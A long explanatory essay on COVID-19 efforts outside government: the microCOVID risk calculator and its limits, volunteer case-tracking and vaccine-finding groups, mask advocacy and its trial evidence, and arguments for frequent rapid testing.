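In *COVID-19 Activity Risk Calculator as a Gamified Public Health Intervention Tool*, Natraj, Bhide and colleagues (2022) promoted their own calculator and thought that those made by non-scientists could be complicated and leave out too much. They rated microCOVID slow to use, which is fair. They also marked it as ignoring variants, though the microCOVID group had twice raised its estimates to account for them.

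If the housemates had never published their calculator, people could still have looked up their risk elsewhere. Peter Hurford of the research group Rethink Priorities had made a similar one, which gave the chance of infection as odds. The housemates' own contribution was mostly the unit and the budget.

### Whether the numbers were right

Nobody seems to have checked any of the four calculators against infections among its users. In *Uncertainty Estimation*, the microCOVID Project judged that its calculator's results were probably within a factor of 3 of the truth and almost certainly within a factor of 10. The group had replaced the main numbers in the model with ranges and run a simulation. For an hour-long unmasked meeting indoors, the calculator gave 236 microCOVIDs and the simulation gave 67 to 640. But some of the ranges were guesses, and the simulation could not reveal a mistake in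 the calculator's formula because it used the same formula.

Properly checking microCOVID's estimates would take many people, since even a thousand users who each took on exactly 10,000 microCOVIDs a year should have only about ten infections a year among them. The government of Iwate, a Japanese prefecture of 1.2 million people, used microCOVID to score residents' survey answers about their behaviour. Takahashi, Yamada and colleagues (2022) analyzed 9,741 of these residents in *Increase in people's behavioural risks for contracting COVID-19*, but could not validate the scores because only 15 respondents had had COVID-19.

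Dutch researchers came closest, with a different model. *SARS-CoV-2 Risk Quantification Model and Validation Based on Large-Scale Dutch Test Events* (Kolen, Znidarsic and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's predictions with infections at eight test events, including concerts and football matches. Everyone needed a negative test to enter, and more than 80% took another test five days later. The team found 14 possible infections and confirmed four, two of which happened on the journey home. The team concluded that the results supported the model, but with so few cases, the comparison could reveal only a very large error.

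The Dutch model put the chance of catching the virus from an infected person within 1.5 metres at 0.64% an hour, about a ninth of microCOVID's original 6%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the Dutch figure comes from positive tests, which miss many infections, and averages over all kinds of contact, while microCOVID's is for a conversation. Still, judging by the white paper's own numbers, 14% an hour also seems too high for long meetings. The white paper puts the risk from an infected housemate at 40% for a whole week, about the same as for three hours indoors with an infected friend. The group suggested several reasons, such as housemates keeping apart once someone has symptoms, but admitted that it did not really know.

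A result like "236 microCOVIDs" therefore looks much more exact than it is, so the group showed the margin of error beside each result. Comparisons between activities are more reliable than the totals. If only one person in 600 were infectious, both dinners in the example would carry a third of the risk, and the indoor one would still be 40 times as risky as the outdoor one. But that ratio depends heavily on dividing by 20 for being outdoors, which the white paper calls speculative. In its simulation, the group let that divisor range from 9 to 95. Eating outside is clearly safer, but the calculator could not establish how much safer. The budget is less reliable than the comparisons because it depends on accurate totals.

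The result also depends on how much the user knows about the other person. The microCOVID Project's *Comparing Person Risk methods with an example* describes Rosie, a careful San Franciscan who works from home. If she is treated as an average resident, her chance of being infectious is 5,106 in a million. A calculation based on her shopping trips and walks gives 381, but it mistakenly omits the step that halves her grocery store risk for distance. Correcting this lowers her figure to about 214, a twenty-fourth of the average.

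### Whether people changed what they did

Sinclair and colleagues studied 11,169 people who used Georgia Tech's tool between September 2021 and January 2022. After looking at the risk map, users rated how much more or less willing they were to attend an event of the size they had chosen. The average answer was 0.41 points towards "less" on a five-point scale, with a bigger shift for most large events. This is weak evidence of a change in behaviour because the researchers asked only about intentions and had no comparison group.

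They also found that people overestimated the risk of small gatherings and underestimated the risk of large ones. So a calculator could help people choose better activities for the same total risk, such as seeing a few friends instead of going to a wedding.

*Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Takahashi, Nohara and Kawachi, 2026) tested microCOVID itself in Iwate, following roughly 10,000 people through each of four periods in 2021 and early 2022. After each survey, residents could ask for their risk level, which arrived about a week later. The people who received this feedback did worse than the others in two periods, better in one, and about the same in the fourth.

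The differences were small or came from few people. Among those at low risk in February 2021, about 4% of the people who received feedback had moved to high risk by April, compared with 3% of the rest. In the last period, only 92 people started at high risk, and 19 of them had declined feedback. Residents chose whether to receive feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The score also rises with local infections, so someone could move to high risk without changing their behavior. Even so, the study makes a large benefit from this kind of feedback unlikely, at least when it comes once every two months and a week late.

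The housemates, by contrast, used microCOVID to check an activity before doing it, and they had promised each other to stay within a risk budget. They wanted to see their friends as well as reduce their risk. If an anxious person learns that a masked walk adds almost no risk and starts going on walks, the calculator has worked, even though that person's risk has gone up slightly. Some users said its main benefit was less conflict between housemates. Neither study measured benefits like these.

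### When testing moved home

All these estimates depended on case counts collected by other people, including some volunteers. By 2022 many people were testing themselves at home, and most of their results never reached the official figures. In an online forum question titled *MicroCOVID risk levels inaccurate due to undercounting in data sources vs wastewater data?*, one person pointed out that the amount of virus in sewage in Alameda County, California, had risen above its level of 9 February, while case counts had not risen comparably. The writer concluded that microCOVID was now underestimating the risk, but received no replies.

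The objection was sound, and the white paper's later correction for missed cases would have made the problem worse. The correction multiplies reported cases by

1250 ÷ (days since 12 February 2020 + 25) × √(share of tests that are positive) + 2.

The first term shrinks over time, which made sense while testing was improving. By April 2022, with 5% of tests positive, the formula gave fewer than two and a half infections per reported case, at a time when home testing was leaving more infections unreported. Users could enter their own figures, but they needed to know that the default was wrong.

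Eventually the data feed stopped altogether. In a late version of the microCOVID Project's calculator, users look up local cases and type them in. Georgia Tech's tool closed because of the same loss of data, despite its institutional backing.

### A tool for people who like numbers

The microCOVID Project's *Introduction* describes its intended readers as "comfortable with numbers". The housemates were mostly in their thirties, worked from home and had no regular contact with anyone at high risk. Shaya admitted that the model was of little use on questions about children because none of the team were parents. People with crowded homes or jobs in shops were at greater risk from the virus and had less freedom to act on a calculation.

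The group did try to reach them by adding ready-made examples, so that users could pick a trip to the grocery store without entering every detail, and a budget of 10% a year for people who could not avoid risk. Other developers found that presentation helped. After Milwaukee residents tried a risk tool, its makers replaced tables of numbers with charts and added a video, as Keval, Titi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Community focus groups about a COVID-19 individual risk assessment tool*.

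A better-designed calculator still helps only the people who visit it. Users of Georgia Tech's tool came disproportionately from liberal-leaning counties, and users from those counties also responded more to learning they had misjudged a risk. Sinclair and colleagues ran social media advertisements, some aimed at conservatives, but the advertisements drew only 3,663 clicks in total.

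## Volunteers who counted cases and located vaccines

Risk calculators such as microCOVID needed data on how many people in an area had the virus. In early March 2020 nobody knew, because hardly anyone in the US had taken a test. CDC had just stopped publishing the national number of tests, saying that states now did most of the testing. Two journalists at *The Atlantic*, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, asked every state how many people it had tested. On 6 March they could verify tests for only 1,895 people nationwide, while the White House was talking about a capacity of tens or hundreds of thousands of tests a day. They tell the story in 99% Invisible's *Pandemic Tracking and the Future of Data*.

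The next day they teamed up with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had his own tracking spreadsheet, and called for volunteers. Their COVID Tracking Project collected the country's figures for tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths every day for a year. In January 2021 another group, VaccinateCA, began calling California pharmacies to find out which had vaccines. Both groups did work that most people assumed the government was doing.

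### Three hours every afternoon

Each afternoon, volunteers copied the latest totals by hand from the website of every state and territory's health department, and others checked the entries. Some figures appeared only in PDFs or in livestreamed press conferences, which other trackers' automated tools could not read. The work took about three hours, and the team published the results in the early evening. More than 800 volunteers and staff took part, according to UCSF Library's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*. Up to 30 of them were paid contractors, according to the Online Archive of California's *COVID Tracking Project records*.

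The COVID Tracking Project's volunteers assumed that the government had better numbers and would soon publish them. Then they noticed that the figures Vice President Mike Pence read at press conferences were very close to their own. They suspected that the government was using their data, and a Trump administration report later confirmed this by citing the project in its footnotes. According to the project's home page, *Our Analysis*, the CDC, HHS, FDA and more than 1,000 academic papers have used its data. Erin Kissane, the managing editor, found it alarming that the federal government could do no better than volunteers reading websites.

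The CDC released its own tracker in early May, more than eight weeks after the volunteers started. BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void* reports that late that spring the agency also set up a team of more than a dozen people to collect figures from state websites overnight and confirm them with the states in the morning. The volunteers had been doing the same work since March, except for the morning check.

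### What was wrong with the official numbers

The volunteers learned from reading 56 sets of figures every day how unreliable many were. Two of the project's staff summarized the problems in *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (The Atlantic, 2021).

| Figure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Tests | Some states counted tests and others counted people tested. Results sent by fax reached the totals late and in large batches, if at all. States lost track of rapid tests in schools and nursing homes. |
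| Cases | At least five states and territories published only confirmed cases. Others mixed in probable cases or did not explain their definition. |
| Deaths | CDC gave states no guidance on counting. Some counted deaths among known cases, others counted death certificates, and many combined the two. |
| People ever admitted to hospital | Twenty states never published a figure, so the national total was far too low. |

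These differences could mislead officials. Suppose 1,000 people take a total of 2,000 tests, and 100 of them test positive once each. A state that counts people will report that 10% were positive, while a state that counts tests will report 5%. States used percentages like these to decide on travel rules and reopening.

Some of the differences mattered little. The project found that counting deaths among known cases, which many people believed exaggerated the toll, fell short of the slower federal count by about as much on average as the other method did.

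The volunteers made mistakes too. For months they calculated many states' total tests by adding positive and negative results, which sometimes meant adding a count of people to a count of specimens. They removed the misleading tables in September 2020 and corrected the totals state by state.

The volunteers could also use their independent count to tell when official data had become trustworthy. In July 2020 the Trump administration ordered hospitals to report to HHS instead of CDC. The change caused confusion at first, and the project wrote about the problems. Over the following months, though, the federal figures for current hospital patients came to match the volunteers' so closely that the project treated the federal figures as its most reliable guide to the pandemic.

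### Handing the work back

In late March 2020, Kissane told a reporter that "we hope the CDC will put us out of business" (Columbia Journalism Review, *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone. Can we see clearly now?*). The project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021, a year after it began. Its founders thought federal data had improved enough for them to stop, and that compiling it "is properly the work of federal public health agencies" (Campus Technology, *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data*, 2021). Johns Hopkins University, which already ran a well-known tracker, took over the testing figures.

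Without the project, Americans would still have had counts of cases and deaths. The *New York Times* compiled its own from more than 100 state and local sources and maintained it for three years, according to FlowingData's *NYT switches to CDC data for their Covid dashboard* (2023). The project contributed more by counting tests and hospital patients and by explaining the flaws in the data. It provided national testing figures at least eight weeks earlier than the country would otherwise have had them. Its lead was probably longer for usable figures, since CDC needed just over a year to bring every state into its electronic reporting system. The project's staff say its data helped hospitals anticipate surges, but they give no examples, and it is hard to identify a decision that would have been different without it.

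### Phoning the pharmacies

In mid-January 2021 California reported that it had given only 27% of the vaccine doses it had received, which put it 49th among the states. Yet eligible people were making dozens of calls without finding a shot. The state's health website had no links to walk-up or drive-up sites and no help desk, according to Iowa Public Radio (2021). Patrick McKenzie, an American living in Japan who worked for Patrick Collison's company Stripe, suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website listing available doses. He describes what followed in Works in Progress' *The story of VaccinateCA* (2022).

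About ten people, mostly from the technology industry, organized the effort overnight in an online chat room. McKenzie called a San Francisco pharmacy and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine. The pharmacist answered without asking who he was, so the group knew that outsiders could get the information. On the first day, just over 70 volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 places that had the vaccine.

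Callers asked each pharmacist who could get a shot and how to book one. Some chains played a recorded message sending people to an unhelpful website, so the group trained its callers to ignore the message and press 4 for the pharmacist. Callers typed the answers into a shared database, and new entries appeared on the public website within about a minute, with a note of how recent they were.

By McKenzie's arithmetic, checking every pharmacy in California would take few workers. The state had about 6,000 pharmacies, and one call-centre worker could reach about 100 a day, so 60 workers could check them all daily and 20 could do it every three days. By the second week, volunteers alone were struggling to make a few hundred calls a day. McKenzie then obtained free use of a call centre in Guadalajara, Mexico, where five workers brought the daily total to more than 500.

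The group's website had tens of thousands of users a day at its peak. Google, which reached far more people, began showing the group's data in its search results and maps on 2 March. Google had reliable information on only 127 Californian sites, and VaccinateCA added about 5,000. The group then expanded nationwide, partly by having volunteers watch county health departments' Facebook pages for announcements of temporary clinics. In May it was tracking more than 75,000 locations.

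VaccinateCA raised about $1.2 million. It spent roughly half on about ten employees and the other half on commercial call centres. California's official booking site, My Turn, cost more than $50 million in 2021, though it also handled appointments.

### Why no agency made the calls

McKenzie's main explanation is that no agency was responsible for getting the doses used. The federal government sent about half directly to pharmacy chains and some to states, which passed them on to counties and clinics. Each office could see only part of the supply. A shipping record might list one address for a hospital system that then split the vials among several sites.

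Officials hoped to fix this with software that would connect all these systems, which required everyone's cooperation. One told McKenzie that union rules prevented the government from using volunteers for such work. McKenzie accepted this but could not understand why no agency hired a call centre. The government had also let some pharmacy chains keep their stock off the federal website, Vaccines.gov, to get them to take part. McKenzie says the site omitted about half the country's doses when it launched in May.

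An official working on distribution had raised a more reasonable objection, that a wrong listing could send elderly people on a wasted journey and that a website would not help people without smartphones. McKenzie replied that the map would improve with use and that helping the people it could reach was worthwhile. Five days later the official wrote to say how impressed they were.

McKenzie's account is one-sided. He strongly opposed California's policy of steering doses towards disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and some of his explanations are guesses, such as that governors did not want the president to get the credit. His point about the telephone is much stronger, because his group tried it and it worked.

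### How many lives

McKenzie assumes that giving 10,000 people their shots one day earlier saves one life. He calls each shot moved forward by one day a "dose-day" and believes the partnership with Google gained "many millions" of them. Five million dose-days would save 500 lives. But he claims "many thousands of lives" in the opening of his essay and "a few thousand" in Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. Saving 3,000 lives would take 30 million dose-days, for example by vaccinating three million people ten days earlier. He doesn't show how the group could have gained that many.

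McKenzie's value for each dose-day is also generous. At the peak in January 2021, a little over 3,000 of the country's 330 million people were dying each day, or about one in 100,000. His figure is ten times that. It may be fair for the very old, or if each shot also protects other people, but it is too high for most of the younger people vaccinated later, especially once deaths fell in the spring.

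More importantly, while vaccine was scarce, a person who found a dose through VaccinateCA often took one that somebody else would have had that day. The group sped up vaccination only when it found doses that would have stayed in a freezer. It found some in San Bernardino County, where a caller noticed that the county's booking site listed no Rite Aid pharmacies, although a Rite Aid pharmacist was telling people to book there. All 13 Rite Aids in the county had vaccine, but none had any appointments. The pharmacist rang the county, which fixed the problem within about half an hour and freed more than 500 doses. If those doses would otherwise have waited another week, the call gained 3,500 dose-days, or about a third of a life by McKenzie's rule. McKenzie had hoped to find many more cases this dramatic, but did not.

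Nobody seems to have independently estimated how many lives VaccinateCA saved. Marginal Revolution's *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022) praises the group but relies on McKenzie's essay. The group could have saved a few hundred lives, but thousands looks too high. Even if it saved only 50, the cost of $24,000 per life would be very low by American health care standards, though that figure excludes the volunteers' time.

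### Facts that anyone could check and copy

Nobody needs a licence to publish that a pharmacy has vaccine, at least in the US. When VaccinateCA considered working in another country, contacts there warned that the government would have a local team arrested and beaten if the team embarrassed it.

Users could also check the information themselves. Anyone could compare the COVID Tracking Project's figures with a state's own page, or call a pharmacy listed by VaccinateCA to find out whether the listing was right. This helped volunteers with no medical credentials win trust quickly. Google examined VaccinateCA's methods and checked its data against other sources before using it.

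Finally, copying the information took almost no effort. Once a volunteer had spent a few minutes getting an answer from a pharmacist, it could reach a million people without further work from the volunteer. Both groups let others take their data for free, so newspapers, agencies and Google did most of the distribution.

Forecasts are just as easy to copy but much harder to check, because nobody knows for weeks whether they were right. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, left that work for a year to found a volunteer group called Epidemic Forecasting, which he describes on the EA Forum under the name Jan K. The group's website estimated the true number of infections in most countries and showed what might happen with no, mild or strong restrictions. Skilled forecasters estimated infections in a few countries, simple models extended these estimates to the rest, and a large epidemic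 model projected them forward.

Kulveit had expected academic modellers to concentrate on prestigious clients such as the American and British governments. The group soon had more requests than it could handle and had to turn down the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium run by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. Its study of which restrictions slowed the virus appeared in *Science*.

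Other efforts achieved less. The group built a database of government restrictions but dropped it after learning that another Oxford team had built one with 100 volunteers. Kulveit later wondered whether dropping it was a mistake, because the other database was hard to use for modelling. The group also helped a vaccine manufacturer predict where infections would be high enough for a quick trial, but the virus was spreading in so many places that the choice of location made little difference.

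In June 2020 a large funder was willing to pay for forecasts of the second wave. Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let the group hire forecasters in time, and the funder could not give it to a charity it had not vetted. Kulveit thinks the forecasts could have given Western countries about three months' warning, but this is his own judgment, and the group never built the model. Confidentiality agreements prevent him from giving details of much of the advice he did provide.

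### The cost of being relied on

Copying data every day for a year wore people out. Kissane recalled that some of the COVID Tracking Project's volunteers had relatives among the dead they were counting. At VaccinateCA, many people worked on the data at night after their ordinary jobs, and McKenzie spent about half his time raising money. By June 2021 the group's funders thought the shortage was over and redirected grants they had promised. VaccinateCA had planned to continue until the end of August, but it let its staff go at the end of June and cut off its data in early August. A standing team with a secure budget would have been less fragile.

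Volunteers who compile official figures also reproduce the errors and gaps in them. In the summer of 2020, California's reporting system missed laboratory results, so the COVID Tracking Project's figures missed them too, as Kissane discussed with Tableau (2020). Johns Hopkins closed its tracker in 2023 partly because states and counties had been publishing less since 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world’s leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023). VaccinateCA had less of this problem because its callers spoke directly to the people who had the vaccine.

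A good substitute may also relieve the government of pressure to do its job. The Biden administration promised a pandemic dashboard, and the COVID Tracking Project advised on it before closing, but the dashboard had not appeared more than a year into Biden's term, according to 99% Invisible. VaccinateCA deliberately made official failures less visible. Its spokespeople rehearsed polite answers about the state's performance, and it delayed announcing its national site until the president had launched Vaccines.gov. This won it cooperation from officials but meant that fewer people heard how much the official site left out.

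There is little evidence that either group delayed the government. CDC built its own tracker while the volunteers were still working, and members of Congress used the COVID Tracking Project's data in at least 11 letters demanding answers from officials and commercial laboratories. If the volunteers had held back to force the government to act, the public would have had less information in the meantime, and Congress would have had less evidence for its complaints.

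## Outside advocates for masks and rapid tests

Unlike volunteers, who could count cases and phone pharmacies without permission, campaigners for masks and rapid tests needed officials to change their minds. One group wanted the CDC and WHO to advise everyone to wear a mask, and the other wanted the FDA to allow cheap, frequent self-testing at home. Officials eventually did much of what both groups asked, though not always because of their campaigning.

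### The official case against masks

In February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He claimed in the same message that masks did not protect the general public, but that a shortage among health workers would put communities at risk (Axios, *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy*, 2020). In March he said on television that masks "do not work for the general public", according to The Washington Times (2020).

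WHO took the same position. MyJoyOnline's *Do not wear masks if you are not sick* reports a 30 March briefing by Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme. He said there was no specific evidence that mass mask-wearing helped, and some evidence that wearing masks badly could make things worse. He also pointed to a "massive global shortage".

This advice was more reasonable than its critics acknowledged. Nurses spend hours close to sick patients and have learned to fit masks, so they gain far more from them than shoppers do. In March 2020, a box of medical masks in a shopper's cupboard could mean one fewer for a hospital. The evidence for mask use by the public was also weak. WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) cites trials in American university residences, where masks may have reduced flu-like illness but had no effect on laboratory-confirmed influenza.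 Some experts outside government read the evidence the same way. At the start of April, Resolve to Save Lives (2020), a public health group led by a former CDC director, still said there was no strong evidence for masks in the general population.

But a shortage is a reason to ask people not to buy masks. It doesn't justify telling them that masks don't work, and it doesn't apply to masks sewn from old T-shirts.

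### Tufekci, Howard and the Czechs

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina, criticized the official advice on masks in a *New York Times* essay on 17 March. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired* (2020) quotes her argument that officials who treat the public as an adversary can lose its trust. She thought officials could instead have asked people to wear home-made masks, which might be better than nothing.

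Tufekci had only recently begun to support masks. A hostile article in UnHerd (2024) quotes her February piece for *Scientific American*, in which she told readers to wash their hands and not to worry if they couldn't find masks. A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, also titled *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired*, described her argument as plausible but pointed out that she had no evidence that the advice had damaged trust.

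A campaign for home-made masks was already under way in the Czech Republic. Petr Ludwig, a popular science writer, co-founded what became the volunteer group Masks4All with others including a microbiologist and a particle physicist. #Masks4All's *Wear a homemade mask to slow the spread of COVID-19* claims that nearly all Czechs were wearing home-made masks within three days, and that this led the government to make masks compulsory. Slovakia, Bosnia and Austria issued similar orders by the end of March.

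The Czech government closed schools, shops and borders at about the same time as people began wearing masks, so nobody could tell how much the masks had contributed. The case numbers therefore didn't support the campaigners' claim that masks worked, or the prime minister's claim that a simple cloth mask cut the spread by 80%. The following winter the country had one of the highest death rates in the world.

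Jeremy Howard, a data scientist at the University of San Francisco, brought the campaign to the US with an article in *The Washington Post* on 28 March. In an interview reproduced by #Masks4All, he said the article had come out "into a void", with no mainstream discussion of masks. Tufekci's essay, however, had appeared 11 days earlier. Within a week of his article, Howard was briefing a group of senators.

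### Why CDC changed its advice

On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in shops and other places where people could not easily keep apart. The dates cast doubt on #Masks4All's claim that Howard's article created enough "buzz" to bring this about within days.

| Date in 2020 | Advocates | Officials and new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Tufekci's essay | |
| 27 March | | CDC publishes a study of nursing home residents near Seattle who had the virus but no symptoms |
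| 28 March (a Saturday) | Howard's article | |
| 30 March | | CDC's director says the agency is reviewing its mask advice |
| 1 April | | Adams says his office has asked CDC to reconsider. CDC publishes a study from Singapore of people who passed on the virus before they felt ill |
| 2 April | Howard briefs senators | |
| 3 April | | CDC recommends cloth masks |

On the Monday after Howard's article, CDC's director, Robert Redfield, said the agency was "critically" re-reviewing its advice. In the interview, Michigan Public's *CDC Director On Models For The Months To Come* (2020), he said that as many as 25% of infected people might have no symptoms, and that others probably released virus for up to 48 hours before they felt ill. If so, asking only sick people to wear masks would miss many of those spreading the disease. Adams gave a similar reason on 1 April, according to The Hill. In July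 he admitted that officials had been wrong in March but blamed the scientific knowledge of the time, according to FOX6's *Surgeon general urges face coverings* (2020).

New evidence can't fully explain the change, though. CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* cites seven studies of infection without symptoms, and only two came from the week before the change. The other five had appeared by mid-March, before Tufekci's essay. Some were shaky, and the woman at the centre of the earliest, a German case from January, turned out to have had mild symptoms. Still, CDC had most of its evidence for at least two weeks before it acted.

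Outside pressure may partly explain the timing. Michael Basso, a CDC scientist who had been arguing for masks inside the agency, told Ben Smith of *The New York Times* that summer that Tufekci's public criticism had been the "tipping point". Basso already agreed with her and was one official among many, but his account is the best direct evidence that any of the advocates made a difference. By the end of March, the head of China's disease control agency and a former FDA commissioner were also recommending masks. CDC would probably have changed its advice that spring anyway, so Tufekci most likely sped up the change by a few days or weeks. Howard's group arrived too late to start the review, but it taught many people how to make a mask.

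WHO did not change its guidance on masks until 5 June. HSToday's *New Research Leads WHO to Change its Stance on Face Masks* attributes the change to studies from the preceding weeks. But in the new guidance, WHO conceded that there was still no high-quality or direct evidence for mask-wearing by healthy people in the community. It based its decision on studies of spread by people without symptoms, observational evidence from several countries, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of physical distancing. WHO acted before it had the trials it wanted, as the advocates had been urging since March.

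### The village trial in Bangladesh

*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial, the largest, in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. The researchers paired the villages and randomly chose one from each pair to receive free masks. In those villages, they also had promoters remind people to wear masks in mosques and markets, and asked local leaders to set an example. The eight-week study covered 342,183 adults. Staff asked about symptoms, then took blood samples from those who reported any and agreed to be tested.

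| | Comparison villages | Mask villages |
|---|---|---|
| People wearing a mask properly | 13.3% | 42.3% |
| People keeping their distance in public | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Adults with symptoms and antibodies to the virus | 0.76% | 0.68% |

After statistical adjustment, symptomatic infections were about 9% lower in the mask villages, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to no difference. The estimated reduction was 11% for surgical masks and 6% for cloth masks, but the interval for cloth ran from 22% lower to 10% higher. This gives only weak support to Masks4All's campaign for home-made cloth masks.

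Distancing increased along with mask wearing in Bangladesh, although WHO and others had worried that people in masks would feel safe and stop keeping apart. This is good news for mask campaigns, but it also means that some of the 9% could be due to distancing.

Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found a more serious problem. The mask villages had 1,086 recorded infections, only 20 fewer than the other villages. The infection rate was lower in the mask villages mainly because staff had enrolled more people there, 170,497 against 156,938. The staff who asked for consent knew which villages were getting masks and may have been keener to enrol people there. Chikina and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with masks having a modest direct effect or none.

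The criticism by Chikina and colleagues weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The mask villages had about 13,600 more participants than the comparison villages. At the comparison villages' infection rate, these extra participants would have had about 96 recorded infections. Uneven enrolment alone could explain the result only if they had almost none, and Chikina and colleagues accept that so large a difference may be unlikely. But participants decided for themselves whether to report a cough, and living in a village where masks were being promoted could easily have affected that decision. The most reasonable reading is that surgical masks had a small benefit.

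### The Cochrane dispute

In early 2023 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The review concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to rates of confirmed influenza or COVID-19. NEJM Journal Watch notes that only six of the review's 78 trials took place during the pandemic, and that participants often did not do what the researchers asked.

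Opponents of mask rules took this as vindication. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, then wrote that the review could not show whether masks themselves reduce infection, and that its plain-language summary was open to misinterpretation. She also called public remarks by the lead author, Tom Jefferson, inaccurate.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to wear a mask needs to know how much it protects the wearer, while a government deciding whether to run a mask campaign needs to know how much the campaign would reduce risk across the population. Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's risk by 30%, and a campaign persuades an extra 30% of people to wear one. Average risk then falls by only 9%, not counting any protection to others. A trial with a few thousand people would usually miss an effect that small, although the effect would be well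 worth having across a whole country.

In *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that officials should judge policies as they judge drugs, by the best randomized trials. He rejects the Bangladesh result because of the reanalysis and counts the other two mask trials of the pandemic as negative. One, in Denmark, tested only whether surgical masks protect the wearer. In the other, reported in *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness* (2024), Nanque, Jensen and colleagues gave out two-layer cloth masks in the capital of Guinea-Bissau. By contrast, *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (2026) argues that reviewers of mask studies hid important differences by leaving out observational research or pooling studies of different designs.

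Prasad is right that the trials give little support to the boldest claims of 2020. Masks4All cited "overwhelming scientific evidence" that never existed. But a cloth mask costs very little, and small benefits add up when thousands are dying. About 2,000 Americans were dying each day in late April. If the advocates brought the CDC's advice forward by two weeks, and masks prevented 6% of infections in that time, the estimate for cloth masks in Bangladesh, they would have saved roughly 1,700 lives. The true figure could be zero, since the cloth result was compatible with no effect and many people were at home that month.

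### Why a worse test can be better

In the summer of 2020, Michael Mina, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Daniel Larremore, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, began arguing for rapid antigen tests, which detect viral protein on a paper strip within about 15 minutes. They miss more infections than a laboratory PCR test, which copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Mina wanted the government to pay for strips cheap enough for people to test themselves every day or two.

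The argument depends on how the amount of virus in the body changes during an infection. For the first few days there is too little for any test to find. The virus then multiplies very quickly, and a person can become contagious within a day or so of turning positive on PCR. The amount peaks around the time symptoms begin and falls over the next week or so, but PCR can keep detecting harmless fragments for weeks. A rapid test works best near the peak, when finding the infection matters most. *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* reports that BinaxNOW, a common American test, detected 85.7% of infections with a lot of virus but only 36.4% of those with little, when the person may no longer be contagious. Researchers who later infected British volunteers on purpose found a similar pattern.

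A hypothetical example shows how much the frequency of testing and the speed of results matter. Suppose PCR always detects an infection from day 3, and an infected person is contagious on days 4 to 9. The rapid test misses the infection 30% of the time on contagious days and always misses it on other days. People test in the morning and isolate as soon as they get a positive result.

| Testing plan | Average number of contagious days spent among other people, out of 6 |
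|---|---|
| PCR once a week, results after five days | 5.6 |
| PCR once a week, results after two days | 3.9 |
| Rapid test once a week | 3.9 |
| PCR once a week, immediate results | 2.1 |
| Rapid test every other day | 1.3 |

A five-day wait for results makes a PCR test nearly useless for preventing infections, and many Americans waited at least that long in July 2020. Even a perfect weekly test with instant results prevents fewer infections than a mediocre test taken every other day, because a person can become contagious the day after testing.

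More detailed models support this. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* simulated a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day term. Weekly testing led to 1,840 infections with a test that was 70% sensitive and 1,118 with one that was 90% sensitive. Testing every two days with the less sensitive test led to only 243. When the college tested only students with symptoms, nearly everyone caught the virus. The idea was not fringe, as Rochelle Walensky, who co-wrote the paper, became director of the CDC the following January. According to the review *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, Larremore's study also found that sensitivity mattered less than frequency and speed.

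When England began testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential homes in April 2020, laboratories could not keep up and results were slow. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* used data from a Cambridge laboratory to show that screening prevents more infections when demand is just below a laboratory's capacity than when it is above it.

These calculations all assume that people test on schedule and stay at home after a positive result. The invented example also assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the infection, but someone who swabs badly may get repeated false negatives.

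### Slovakia and Liverpool try it

Slovakia tested most of its population between late October and early November 2020. Medical staff took the swabs, and anyone who tested positive had to quarantine with their household. People who refused a test were supposed to stay at home. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Martin Pavelka and colleagues counted about 5.3 million tests and 50,000 positive results. In the 45 counties that held two rounds a week apart, the share of people testing positive fell by 58%. The country had also closed many schools and restricted movement, but their model suggested that these measures alone could not explain such a steep fall. The decline didn't last, and Slovak hospitals were filling up again by the end of the year.

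Liverpool opened free testing to everyone who lived or worked in the city on 6 November, with soldiers running many of the sites. Among people without symptoms, its rapid test, made by Innova, found only 40% of the infections that PCR found, though it did much better when there was a lot of virus. In a 2022 *BMJ* paper, Xingna Zhang and colleagues compared Liverpool with a weighted mix of similar areas. They estimated that the city had 43% fewer COVID-19 hospital admissions during the four weeks of most intensive testing, and 25% fewer over the whole period to early January.

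These are large effects for an imperfect test, but neither place was chosen at random, and both had other restrictions in force. Testing in Slovakia also came with compulsory quarantine, which Mina's plan did not require. *Rapid Antigen Test LumiraDx™ vs. Real Time Polymerase Chain Reaction* still said that solid evidence for mass screening with antigen tests was lacking.

### FDA and the home test

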